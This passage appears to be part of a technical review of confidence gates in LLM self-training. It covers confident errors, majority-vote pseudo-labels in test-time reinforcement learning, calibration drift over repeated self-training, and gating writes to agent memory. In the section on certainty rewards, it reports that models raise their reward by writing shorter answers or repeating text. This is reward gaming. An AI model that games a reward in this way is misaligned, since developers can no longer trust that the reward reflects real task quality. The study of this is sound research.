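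| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 27.4% | 14.9% | 30.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 24.8% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 24.0% |

The range of 9% to 43% covers only errors on questions whose answers the model knows, but a gate also has to deal with errors on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Mistral-7B knew the answers to about 646. With ordinary-sounding prompts it got roughly 32 of those wrong, and it was certain of about 6 of the 32. It never answered about 318 other questions correctly in six attempts. If it was certain of only 5% of its wrong answers to those, they would add 16 confident errors, well over twice as many as the 6. Simhi and colleagues left errors of that kind to future work in their first paper. Their range therefore shows that confident errors occur even where the model has the knowledge, but a developer can't tell from it how many errors in total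 will pass the gate.

### Four kinds of error

*HACK* sorts errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one:

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A well-placed confidence gate blocks hesitation and informed hedging but lets through certainty misalignment and uninformed guesses. A different prompt may correct certainty misalignment, because the right answer is already in the model's weights, but correcting an uninformed guess requires getting the answer from outside the model.

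Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that their knowledge test had separated two different kinds of error. They subtracted the model's average activations on wrong answers from its average activations on right ones, and added the result to the activations while the model was answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so the gap supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

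They also tested whether these errors were random slips by comparing confident errors across seven groups of ordinary-sounding prompts. On Natural Questions, the overlap between the confident errors in any two groups (the share of errors in either group that appeared in both) averaged 13% to 41%, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. For random sets of errors of the same size, it was 4% to 14%, so confident errors recur more than chance would predict. But the overlap was usually below a third, which means that more than half of the confident errors in one group typically don't recur in the other. Asking the same question in different words should therefore expose many of these errors, though far from all.

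Instruction tuning made Mistral-7B more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had 0.9 or more, so a gate at 0.9 would have admitted them. Yet when each version had its own threshold, the tuned one didn't consistently do worse. Its share of high-confidence errors was higher on TriviaQA but lower on Natural Questions, at least when confidence was measured by first-token probability. This fits the earlier evidence that a new threshold can correct for some of the changes that post-training makes to token probabilities.

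How well do existing methods catch certainty misalignment? Simhi and colleagues scored each method by the share of these errors that it prevented, and averaged the results over six models:

- **Special prompts**, including one that asks the model to reflect on its answer, did worst.
- **Certainty methods**, which decline to answer when sampled answers disagree or entropy is high, did somewhat better. They had scored well on errors in general, so the drop was large.
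- **Probes** on the activations did better still, and scored only slightly lower on these errors than on others.
- **A probe trained mostly on confident errors** did best, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

Certainty methods did poorly partly because the researchers had selected errors with high certainty. The result still shows why a developer shouldn't judge a gate by its average performance on errors. The probes' better performance is more informative, but these probes learned from labelled answers to the same sets of questions, and earlier results showed that probes often fail on new kinds of question.

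### Why more samples don't remove a systematic error

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show which confident errors a developer can remove by sampling more answers. They studied a method in which a model samples several answers to a question, takes the most common one as a pseudo-label and trains towards it.

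A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, or the most likely answer may be right but lose the vote because of bad luck in the sampling. Let $B$ be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the vote picks something other than the most likely answer. With two possible answers, the probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

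$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

More samples reduce $V$. If the model gives the right answer with probability $\rho$ and the developer takes $m$ independent samples, then

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

When $B = 0$, the error $U$ equals $V$ and shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. When $B = 1$, it equals $1 - V$ and grows towards certainty. Suppose that the right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. With 33 samples the bound on $V$ is $e^{-2.64}$, or about 0.07, so the wrong answer wins at least about 93% of the time. The bound is cautious, and the exact probabilities are higher:

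| Samples | Lowest chance that the wrong answer wins, from the bound | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 84% |
| 33 | 93% | 99.2% |
| 65 | 99.4% | 99.96% |

A single sample would be wrong only 70% of the time, so voting makes this pseudo-label worse. If the right answer had probability 0.7 instead, it would win the vote as often as the wrong answer does here. Adding votes makes the model's preferred answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

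A confidence gate has some protection that plain voting lacks, because it also requires a minimum level of agreement. As the number of samples grows, the share that agree settles at the answer's true probability. A wrong answer with probability 0.7 will therefore end up with about 70% agreement, which is too low for a gate at 0.9. More samples help here, since they make it less likely that the answer reaches 90% by luck. They do nothing about a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time:

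| Probability of the wrong answer | Passes a gate at 0.9 with 10 samples | Passes with 33 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 98% |

Sampling can't reveal this second kind of error. If a model gives its most common answer 97% of the time on each of two questions, and that answer is right for one and wrong for the other, no calculation based on the level of agreement can tell the questions apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to identify a wrong most-likely answer without outside supervision, and they designed their training method to deal only with sampling noise. The same problem can affect a confidence score that a model has learned to report, if the score tracks how consistent the model's answers are.

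They also found that agreement became misleading when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority answers to AIME25, the 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition for school students. Nearly all of these majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the average share of samples agreeing with the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy ended at zero. An agreement gate at 0.9 would have rejected many early answers and then admitted nearly all the later ones, which were no better.

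The fall in accuracy is small in absolute terms, because the untrained model was right only 0.8% of the time. The rise in agreement is more important, because it shows that training can remove the disagreement that a gate relies on without making the answers more correct. This doesn't always happen. A related model with 7 billion parameters improved on the same problems under the same methods. Its initial accuracy was also very low, at 6.1%, so average accuracy alone doesn't predict whether training will make a model more or less accurate.

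### Harder questions and larger models

How often the most common answer is wrong depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on three sets of maths problems, using small models. Their accuracy figures for a majority vote over 16 answers imply these shares of wrong majorities:

| Problems | Majority answer wrong |
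|---|---|
| MATH-500, a mixed set of school competition problems | 35% |
| AMC, a harder competition | 51% |
| AIME 2024, the hardest of the three | 81% |

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) similarly reports that on complex reasoning tasks, correct solutions are often a minority of the samples. The share of problems where the most common answer is wrong is an upper limit on the share where an agreement gate would admit a wrong answer, because the most common answer may have too little agreement to pass the gate. But a system that trains on every most common answer, as in Huang and colleagues' early experiment, would learn from all the wrong ones.

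Newer models make fewer errors on problems like these, but they still make systematic ones. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models with 8, 20 and 30 billion parameters on 150 problems from recent maths competitions. The majority answer among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have found the correct answer.

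Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers from the same model, and replaced the original majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. Requiring five or six to agree changed very few answers, and requiring seven or eight changed none, so more reasoning of the same kind almost never overturned a wrong vote. When the model instead wrote eight programs to solve the problem, and at least six gave the same new answer, replacing the original answer corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. They didn't isolate the reason for the difference, but running a program may avoid some mistakes that the model repeats whenever it reasons in words.

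In another test, a more accurate model checked a weaker model's answers. When at least seven of the more accurate model's eight answers agreed with each other but differed from the weaker model's vote, the new answer was right 84% of the time. Among these cases, when all eight agreed, it was right only 54% of the time. The unanimous cases came from just five different problems, so they don't show that unanimity is generally a bad sign, but they do show that a fairly strong reasoning model can give the same wrong answer eight times out of eight.

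Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version was of its own, or slightly more certain. There is less evidence on the leading commercial models, and it mostly concerns stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of 100%. Larger models know more, so they should make fewer confident errors on common facts, but size helps less on the unfamiliar subjects that a system most needs to learn.

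### Why a good average can hide a bad top end

There is still solid evidence that confidence is informative on average. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, right answers had higher certainty than wrong ones overall, wherever they put the threshold. In Ma and Zhang's study, when the original vote was wrong, usually no five of the eight further answers agreed, so an agreement gate would have stopped most of those errors. Confidence gates are therefore defensible where errors come from guessing, because guesses tend to vary from one sample to the next. They are also defensible where removing most errors is good enough, such as when deciding which answers a person should check first.

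The defence is weaker when a system needs the admitted answers to be almost free of errors. AUROC, the usual evidence for it, compares every right answer with every wrong one, including the many wrong answers with low confidence that any gate would reject. But a gate's reliability depends on the few wrong answers with the highest confidence. Two invented models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right, and every answer has a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.50.

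| | Right answers at 0.99 | Wrong answers at 0.99 | AUROC | False share with a gate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 490 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 0.85 | 0% |
| Bold model | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 0.85 | 8.7% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.85 because the bold model's confident errors are offset by its confidence in more of its right answers. But its gate admits 60 errors, and a stricter threshold can't remove them without also removing the 630 right answers. On a subject where both models are right only 30% of the time, the same rates would leave both AUROCs at 0.85 and the cautious model's false share at zero, but would raise the bold model's false share to 34%.

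A developer should therefore measure the false share directly, at the threshold the gate will use and separately for each important subject. This takes more labelled answers than measuring AUROC, because confident errors are rare when a gate works well. By the calculation in the last section, a developer needs 299 admitted answers with no errors to be 95% sure that the false share is below 1%. Most of the confidence studies described so far are too small to support such a claim about any one subject.

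The gate removes wrong answers that the model was unsure about, so the wrong answers left in memory are ones it was confident about. If the system later rechecks its memory using the same model and the same measure of confidence, most of these errors will pass again, even if the false share is low.

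## Training a model on the answers it is most confident in

Training a model on the answers it is most confident in also changes the model that will score the next candidate answers. Researchers have studied this kind of training mostly on maths problems, where software can compare final answers and the researchers can check them against known solutions afterwards. Models often improve over short runs without being given any correct answers, but over longer runs they tend to become certain of the answers they already preferred, whether or not those answers are right.

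### Filtering answers and rewarding confidence

Developers can use confidence to choose which answers a model learns from, or they can train the model to be more confident.

Fine-tuning on confident pseudo-labels uses confidence only to choose which of the model's own answers to train on. In a recent version, the model writes several solutions to each question and then learns, through direct preference optimization (DPO), to prefer solutions with a common final answer over solutions with a rarer one. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, tested this on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the hardest problems in a set from school maths competitions rose from 22.6% to 25.1% for one model and from 45.4% to 49.6% for the other.

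This method selects solutions only by their final answers. Jang and colleagues found that solutions with confident, correct answers often contained wrong reasoning, which the model then learns along with the answer. They tried choosing solutions by P(True) instead, asking the model whether both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Training on these solutions raised one model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 30.6% to 37.5%, compared with 34.3% when solutions were chosen by the final answer. Using P(True) brought no further gain on the hardest maths problems.

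Test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced, turns the most common answer into a reward:

1. The model writes many solutions to a question, typically 64.
2. The system finds the most common final answer.
3. Each solution that reaches this answer earns 1 point, and every other solution earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.

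For a question $x$ and a solution $y$, with $N$ solutions sampled, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\bigr].$$

Like the early experiment by Huang, Gu and colleagues, TTRL sets no minimum level of agreement, so it trains on many answers that a confidence gate would reject.

Training a model on its most confident answers can still produce large gains. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four sets of maths problems without the answers, then tested the models on the same problems. Average accuracy rose from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

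Other methods reward certainty itself. One such reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives each one. The reward is the logarithm of the length-normalised probability described earlier. It reaches its maximum of zero when the model gives every token a probability of 1, so the model can increase its reward simply by becoming more certain. Other certainty rewards use the entropy of the model's predictions, the raw probability of the whole solution, or how far the predictions are from giving every possible token the same probability.

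### Why these rewards sharpen a model's preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards strengthen the preferences a model starts with. Their argument uses the formula from the section on preference training, in which the best possible result of training multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Under TTRL, this multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone, before rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

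$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, so it takes longer.

He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%. The model ends up producing only solutions that reach this answer, in their original proportions. If the correct answer was outvoted from the start, its probability approaches zero. They extend the analysis to the certainty rewards.

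This is consistent with the rise in agreement that Wang, Wang and colleagues saw on AIME25, and it means an agreement gate cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How accuracy rises and then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority-vote reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, it did at least as well as the same model trained on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the tests fell.

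They then varied four training settings across five different rewards. Nearly all the combinations eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until around 1,000 training steps, or about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Majority voting and distance from uniform predictions** made the model worse gradually.
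- **Raw probability** made its answers too short, because the model could raise its reward by writing less.
- **Entropy rewards**, including the average log-probability, led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average certainty.

Models differed widely in how long they could train this way without collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

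Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked. Models trained on all the majority answers improved and then quickly got worse, while performance stayed stable when the wrong answers were masked. In the unmasked runs, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, so each update made the next set of labels worse.

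This is good evidence for filtering in principle, but choosing which labels to mask required the true answers. A confidence gate would miss wrong labels that have high agreement.

Training on every majority answer still captured much of the possible gain. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | Majority answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
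| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% |

Training on majority answers gave 58% to 70% of the improvement that training on true answers gave. However, Wang, Lu and colleagues judge a method by the best checkpoint it reaches during training, so a later collapse doesn't count against it. A developer would need some labelled questions to know when to stop training.

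### What happens to individual problems

A model's average score can rise because it learns new answers or because it gives its existing ones more consistently. To separate these possibilities, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a model on each of 25 maths problems for 100 passes, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its most likely answer, but whether that answer was right or wrong didn't change. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

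The outcome seemed to depend on which sampled solution earned the highest reward. When that solution was usually correct, training could move the model towards the right answer even if its most likely answer had been wrong. In the case where the model's answer went from right to wrong, the highest-reward solution alternated between correct and incorrect.

Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems during TTRL and found a similar pattern. Across three models and two problem sets, the models already solved 44.5% of problems reliably before training, and TTRL made those answers more consistent. The models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%.

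The damage was concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues describe these problems as going from correct to incorrect, but not all of Llama's can have, because its overall accuracy on the set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Unless the drops and the overall accuracy were measured at different points in training, many of the drops must have been partial.

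Their account of how a wrong answer takes over is more useful for gates. They tracked the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. While the flip rate was high, neither right nor wrong answers had a stable majority. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples during this period, but in only 3.3% after the flip rate dropped. Once the model got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered. An agreement gate would therefore start admitting wrong answers just as correct ones became rare.

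### Where wrong labels do little harm

Models trained on small sets of problems did not collapse. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 steps in each case. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held when they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random samples. Training on 32 problems also changed the model's behaviour only about half as much as training on 512. They suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises a few local changes and leaves its general way of solving problems intact.

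They then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the model still improved on two other sets of competition problems. Training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards also taught the model to solve two unseen problems that it had previously got wrong. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the same two problems had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model already leaned towards the right answers, so almost any sharpening might have been enough to produce them.

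These gains are in general problem-solving. Some may come from learning to present an answer in the expected format, which He and colleagues cite as an explanation for early gains in this kind of training. If a system is meant to learn a supplier's notice period, learning the wrong one is a failure even if the model's general reasoning improves.

A wrong pseudo-label can also produce mostly correct rewards. In *TTRL*, any solution that differs from the majority answer gets a reward of 0, and most of those solutions may be wrong anyway. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "lucky hit" effect in *TRUER*. Suppose that 5 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 25 give various wrong answers. Those 25 correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are right despite the wrong label.

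The effect is much weaker when the model is confident. Shen and colleagues give an example with 18 solutions that share a wrong answer, 10 that are correct and 4 with other wrong answers. Only those 4 get the right reward, which is 12.5%. In general, if a share $m$ of the solutions agrees on a wrong answer and a share $c$ is correct, the share of correct rewards is

$$1 - m - c.$$

An agreement gate at 0.9 admits only questions with $m$ of at least 0.9. If an admitted question has a wrong label, at most 10% of its rewards can be correct. Lucky hits help explain why TTRL works without a gate, but they offer almost no protection against the wrong labels that pass through one.

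Some rewards can be harmful even when most are correct. Shen and colleagues checked the rewards for a small maths model and found that about 94% were correct both early and late in training. By the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong solutions. These errors matter more than their number suggests, because training makes rewarded solutions more likely.

### Confident errors in stored reasoning steps

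*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) gives the most favourable evidence on confident errors. Its system leaves the language model unchanged. It collects general reasoning instructions in a memory and trains small classifiers to pick a useful one for each step of a new problem. An agreement gate restricts learning to questions on which the model's sampled answers agree. The table shows how well this gate worked with GPT-4.1-mini.

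| Questions | Admitted | Majority answers wrong, all questions | Wrong among admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 40.3% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 159 of 198 | 28.0% | 20.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, physics | 181 of 200 | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 165 of 200 | 27.7% | 17.0% |

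The gate lowered the error rate on every set, but by very different amounts. It removed most of the errors on AIME 2024, but on the graduate-level science questions it let through 80% of the answers, and a fifth of those were wrong.

Tong and Gong then tested whether the confident errors lowered accuracy. On AIME 2025, they trained the classifiers using only the admitted questions that the model had answered correctly. The system's accuracy was 60.00%, compared with 60.33% when they used all the admitted questions. The difference is well within the margin of error, so removing the confident errors didn't help.

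One likely reason is that MILES stores reasoning steps, and a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many good steps. Raters who didn't know which answers were right scored the correctness of individual steps from 0 to 2. Steps from confidently correct solutions averaged 1.85, and those from confidently wrong solutions averaged 1.40.

Only 4 of the 17 admitted answers were wrong, so this experiment could have missed a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about a system that stores the final answers. But it suggests that a developer can tolerate a larger share of wrong answers if the system learns general methods than if it learns facts.

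### Giving uncertain answers less weight

A system can also let confidence control how much it learns from an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, call their version COSE. A single model writes questions, judges their quality, answers them and judges the answers. The weight of each update to the model's answering is

$$w = \mathrm{clip}(v \times c_V \times c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1).$$

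Here $v$ is the model's score for the question's quality, $c_V$ is its confidence in that score, and $c_J$ is its confidence in its judgement of the answer. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 0.36, so the update has about a third of its usual strength. The clip function keeps the weight at 0.1 or above, so COSE, unlike a gate, learns a little even from the judgements it is least confident in.

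Across four models with up to 4 billion parameters, COSE had a higher average score on general reasoning and on maths than the other methods tested, including one that used the model's judgements without weighting them by confidence. On programming tasks, a method that ran the code to check its answers did slightly better than COSE on two of the four models.

The largest reported gains are hard to believe and suggest a problem with the scoring. A model with 0.6 billion parameters went from 44% to 95% on MMLU and from 30% to 83% on graduate-level science questions. Its average on general reasoning rose to 86.5%, close to the 86.8% of a model nearly seven times its size. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is more plausible. Its average rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, compared with 60.3% for the best rival.

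It is also unclear how much the confidence terms contributed. COSE computes the confidence of each token as

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H_t}{\log |\mathcal{V}|},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of possible tokens, and then averages over the tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a model that is torn evenly between two of them still gets a confidence of 0.94. Most judgements should therefore score close to 1, so differences in the weights probably come mainly from the quality score. COSE is encouraging evidence for training on weighted self-judgements, but weaker evidence that confidence is what makes the method work.

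### What five rounds of training do to a gate

Most of these studies ask whether the model gives better answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, instead measured what repeated training does to its confidence. They ran the same loop five times with Qwen3-1.7B:

1. The model answers 3,000 trivia questions, once each.
2. The researchers fine-tune it on all 3,000 of its own answers, going through them twice.
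3. The updated model starts the next round.

Sumit and colleagues tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that weren't in the training set. The original model's confidence averaged 96%, but it was only 57% accurate. To keep this overconfidence from hiding further changes, they first calibrated the model with a temperature of about 10.5 and kept that temperature fixed. They ran the standard loop with three random seeds.

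Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, and AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, which was within the noise. But the calibrated model became overconfident, with average confidence about 5 percentage points above its accuracy. A gate with a fixed threshold would therefore admit more answers, even though the model was no better at answering the questions.

The confidence ranking got worse at the top. Over five rounds, accuracy among the 120 most confident answers, a fifth of the total, fell from 0.867 to 0.800. A gate that admitted only these answers would have let through 16 wrong ones at the start and 24 at the end. Overall accuracy and AUROC hardly reflect this change.

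### Why repeated training makes the model more certain

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more certain. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it trains on a large, fair sample of its own answers, about 70% of them will be A and 30% will be B. These already match its probabilities, so on average the training has no reason to change them. In symbols, with $\nabla$ for the direction in which training pushes the weights,

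$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[\nabla \log p(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This holds for the average update at the model's current weights. A single round of training can still change the model by chance, but the changes shouldn't favour greater certainty. TTRL deliberately breaks this balance by rewarding only the most common answer. A confidence gate also breaks it by removing the less certain answers from the sample.

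Sumit and colleagues ran a loop with neither a vote nor a gate, and the model still became more certain. They traced this to two common choices.

The first was truncated sampling. At each step, the model could choose only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of at least 0.95 was therefore certain to be chosen. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so truncation overstated the model's certainty more often as that certainty grew.

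The second was training on each answer twice. The model had sampled only one answer to each question, so a second pass moved it further towards that answer and away from other answers it might have given.

Sumit and colleagues measured how much of the entropy in the model's generated answers remained after each round:

| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, two passes | 79.5% |
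| Full sampling, two passes | 85.6% |
| Truncated sampling, one pass | 94.4% |
| Full sampling, one pass | 100.3% |

The second pass caused most of the entropy loss, and the extra training steps don't fully explain why. When the model trained twice on a random half of the answers, for the same number of steps as one pass over all of them, it kept only 88.1% of its entropy. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, as the mathematics predicts. Both full-sampling results come from a single seed.

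Calibration could still drift when the entropy of the generated answers held steady. In the run with both causes removed, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended about 7 points too low.

### Correcting the drift without labels

Much of the change was a shift in temperature, which Sumit and colleagues could correct without new labels:

1. Calibrate the original model once, using labelled questions.
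2. Record the average entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of questions.
3. After each round, choose the temperature that brings the new model back to that average on the same questions.

They tried this with many versions of the training loop. In all but one, ECE was within 0.010 of its value when they chose a new temperature using labels. The correction could improve ECE only a little in the standard loop, since the old temperature already gave an ECE of 0.090. It mattered more when training had changed confidence a lot. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, correcting the temperature reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

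The method holds the model's overall uncertainty at its original level, which made sense here because accuracy hardly changed. If training made the model much better or worse, the original level would be the wrong target. It also can't be relied on to repair the ranking, so a gate may still need the changes to training shown here:

| After five rounds | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Average precision |
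|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.741 |
| One pass per round | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.781 |
| Ignoring tokens the model already predicts confidently | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.767 |
| Two full samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.811 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.784 |

Average precision measures ranking, giving most weight to the answers with the highest confidence. It was 0.782 before training, so the standard loop lowered it and a single pass preserved it. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already gives high probability, ranked answers best but left the model underconfident. Adding the label-free temperature cut its ECE from 0.147 to 0.094 and kept its ranking advantage.

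Developers who train a model on its own answers can easily improve the results by making only one pass through those answers, which also takes less compute. The evidence for choosing between the other remedies is weaker, because the differences are small and were all measured on one small model with one set of multiple-choice questions.

### Whether a confidence filter prevents collapse

Sumit and colleagues also tried a simple gate that kept the half of the answers in which the model was most confident in each round, and compared this with keeping a random half. After five rounds, confidence was 4.6 points above accuracy with the confident half and 0.3 points below it with the random half. Training on the confident half also reduced entropy faster. AUROC was about the same, at 0.725 and 0.721, so the gate damaged the model's calibration but not its overall ranking. The result for the confident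 half comes from only one seed, but its direction fits the theory because the gate selected the answers with the least uncertainty.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found growing overconfidence in an earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy*. When they asked two models to revise their answers to MMLU questions over several rounds, ECE tended to rise. This is only indirect evidence about training, because most of their experiments used repeated prompting without changing the weights. They also tested when to recalibrate, but their accounts of the result conflict. In the abstract they favour recalibrating after every round, while in the introduction they report the best ECE from recalibrating once at the end.

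Model collapse occurs when repeated training on generated data narrows what a model produces until rare content disappears and performance eventually falls. Sumit and colleagues explain that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that filtering the data by a model's own confidence can prevent this. The proof applies when the original model is kept fixed and scores several candidate answers to each prompt.

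*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for biased selection. It analyses a process that repeatedly generates samples, keeps a fixed share of them and fits a new model to the ones it kept. Biased selection shifts the average towards the kind of samples the filter tends to keep and makes the samples less varied.

A model trained this way can lose variety quickly. Suppose the model is a normal distribution (a bell curve), and in each round we keep the half of its samples nearest the centre, where probability is highest, and fit a new curve to them. The curve's width falls to 38% of the original after one round, 14% after two and 5% after three. Keeping the data from earlier rounds slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

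The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the filter. Filtering can help if it reliably removes bad samples, but it narrows the range of the model's outputs if it mainly removes unusual ones. A confidence gate removes some of both, since an answer can have low confidence because it is wrong or because it is correct but rare.

It also matters which model scores the answers. The scoring model stays fixed in the proof by Fu, Wang and colleagues, but in the test by Sumit and colleagues each round's model filtered its own answers, so any increase in certainty carried over into the next selection. A developer could avoid that feedback by scoring with a frozen copy of the original model. The copy would still make the original's confident errors, and it would not have been trained on the new subjects the system had learned since.

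## Confidence checks before writing to an agent's memory

A confidence gate can also filter what goes into an external memory, which the model can use without further training. A language model called the memory writer extracts short statements from conversations or documents, and only those that pass the gate are stored. For each later task, the system searches the stored statements and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input.

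How much a gate can help depends on how often the writer is wrong. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested memory systems on long invented conversations with 20 users. The five systems whose entries they could inspect were 32% to 62% accurate, and adding irrelevant dialogue made all five perform worse. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write memories, and these reached 91% to 96% accuracy on the same conversations. Owolabi and colleagues' figure of 92% is in the same range, so a good writer now gets roughly 4 to 9 statements per hundred wrong.

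*MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes two of the ways false entries arise. The writer may invent something nobody said, such as that the user works at Google, or it may store an inference as if the user had stated it, such as that the user has an anxiety disorder.

### Support and truth

A claim can match its source and still be false. If the developer shows the model both the claim and its source, the confidence check measures how well the source supports the claim. If the developer shows only the claim, the check estimates whether the claim is true, based on what the model has already learned.

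Suppose a supplier has just changed its notice period from 60 days to 90, and the model has only the old figure. The table shows four invented candidates.

| Candidate | Source supports it | Model already believed it | True now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, from the new contract | yes | no | yes |
| 60 days, from the old contract | yes | yes | no |
| 30 days, misread from the new contract | no | no | no |
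| The supplier is based in Leeds, which the contract doesn't mention | no | yes | yes |

A gate that scores support saves both contract figures, 90 and 60. A gate that scores prior belief saves the old figure and the supplier's location, but rejects the one new fact. Neither gate catches the outdated contract, which would require information about the source, such as its date.

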